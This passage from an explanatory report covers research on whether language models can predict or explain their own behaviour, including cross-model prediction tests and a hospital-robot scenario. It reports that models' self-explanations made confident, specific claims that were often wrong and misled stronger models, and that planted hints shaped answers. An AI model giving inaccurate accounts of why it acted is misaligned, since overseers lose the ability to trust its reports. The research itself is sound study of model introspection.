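The researchers trained two models on tens of thousands of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of requests they had not trained on. However, they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on their behaviour and saw only the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues directly tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on records of its own behaviour and of the other's. They found no sign of such access, since each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

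The two studies are compatible if inside knowledge helps with some questions and not others. Li and colleagues always planted the same kind of hint, while the causes in the later study were as varied as the requests. In either case, the hospital's language model has no inside knowledge of the robot's driving, because a separate policy controls it. These results suggest that the hospital's model or one on the engineer's laptop could learn to predict the policy from records of edited inputs and the resulting routes.

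Naming the cause unprompted, as the nurse wants, is also harder than predicting the effect of an edit that someone else proposes. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to write full explanations. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones because many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.
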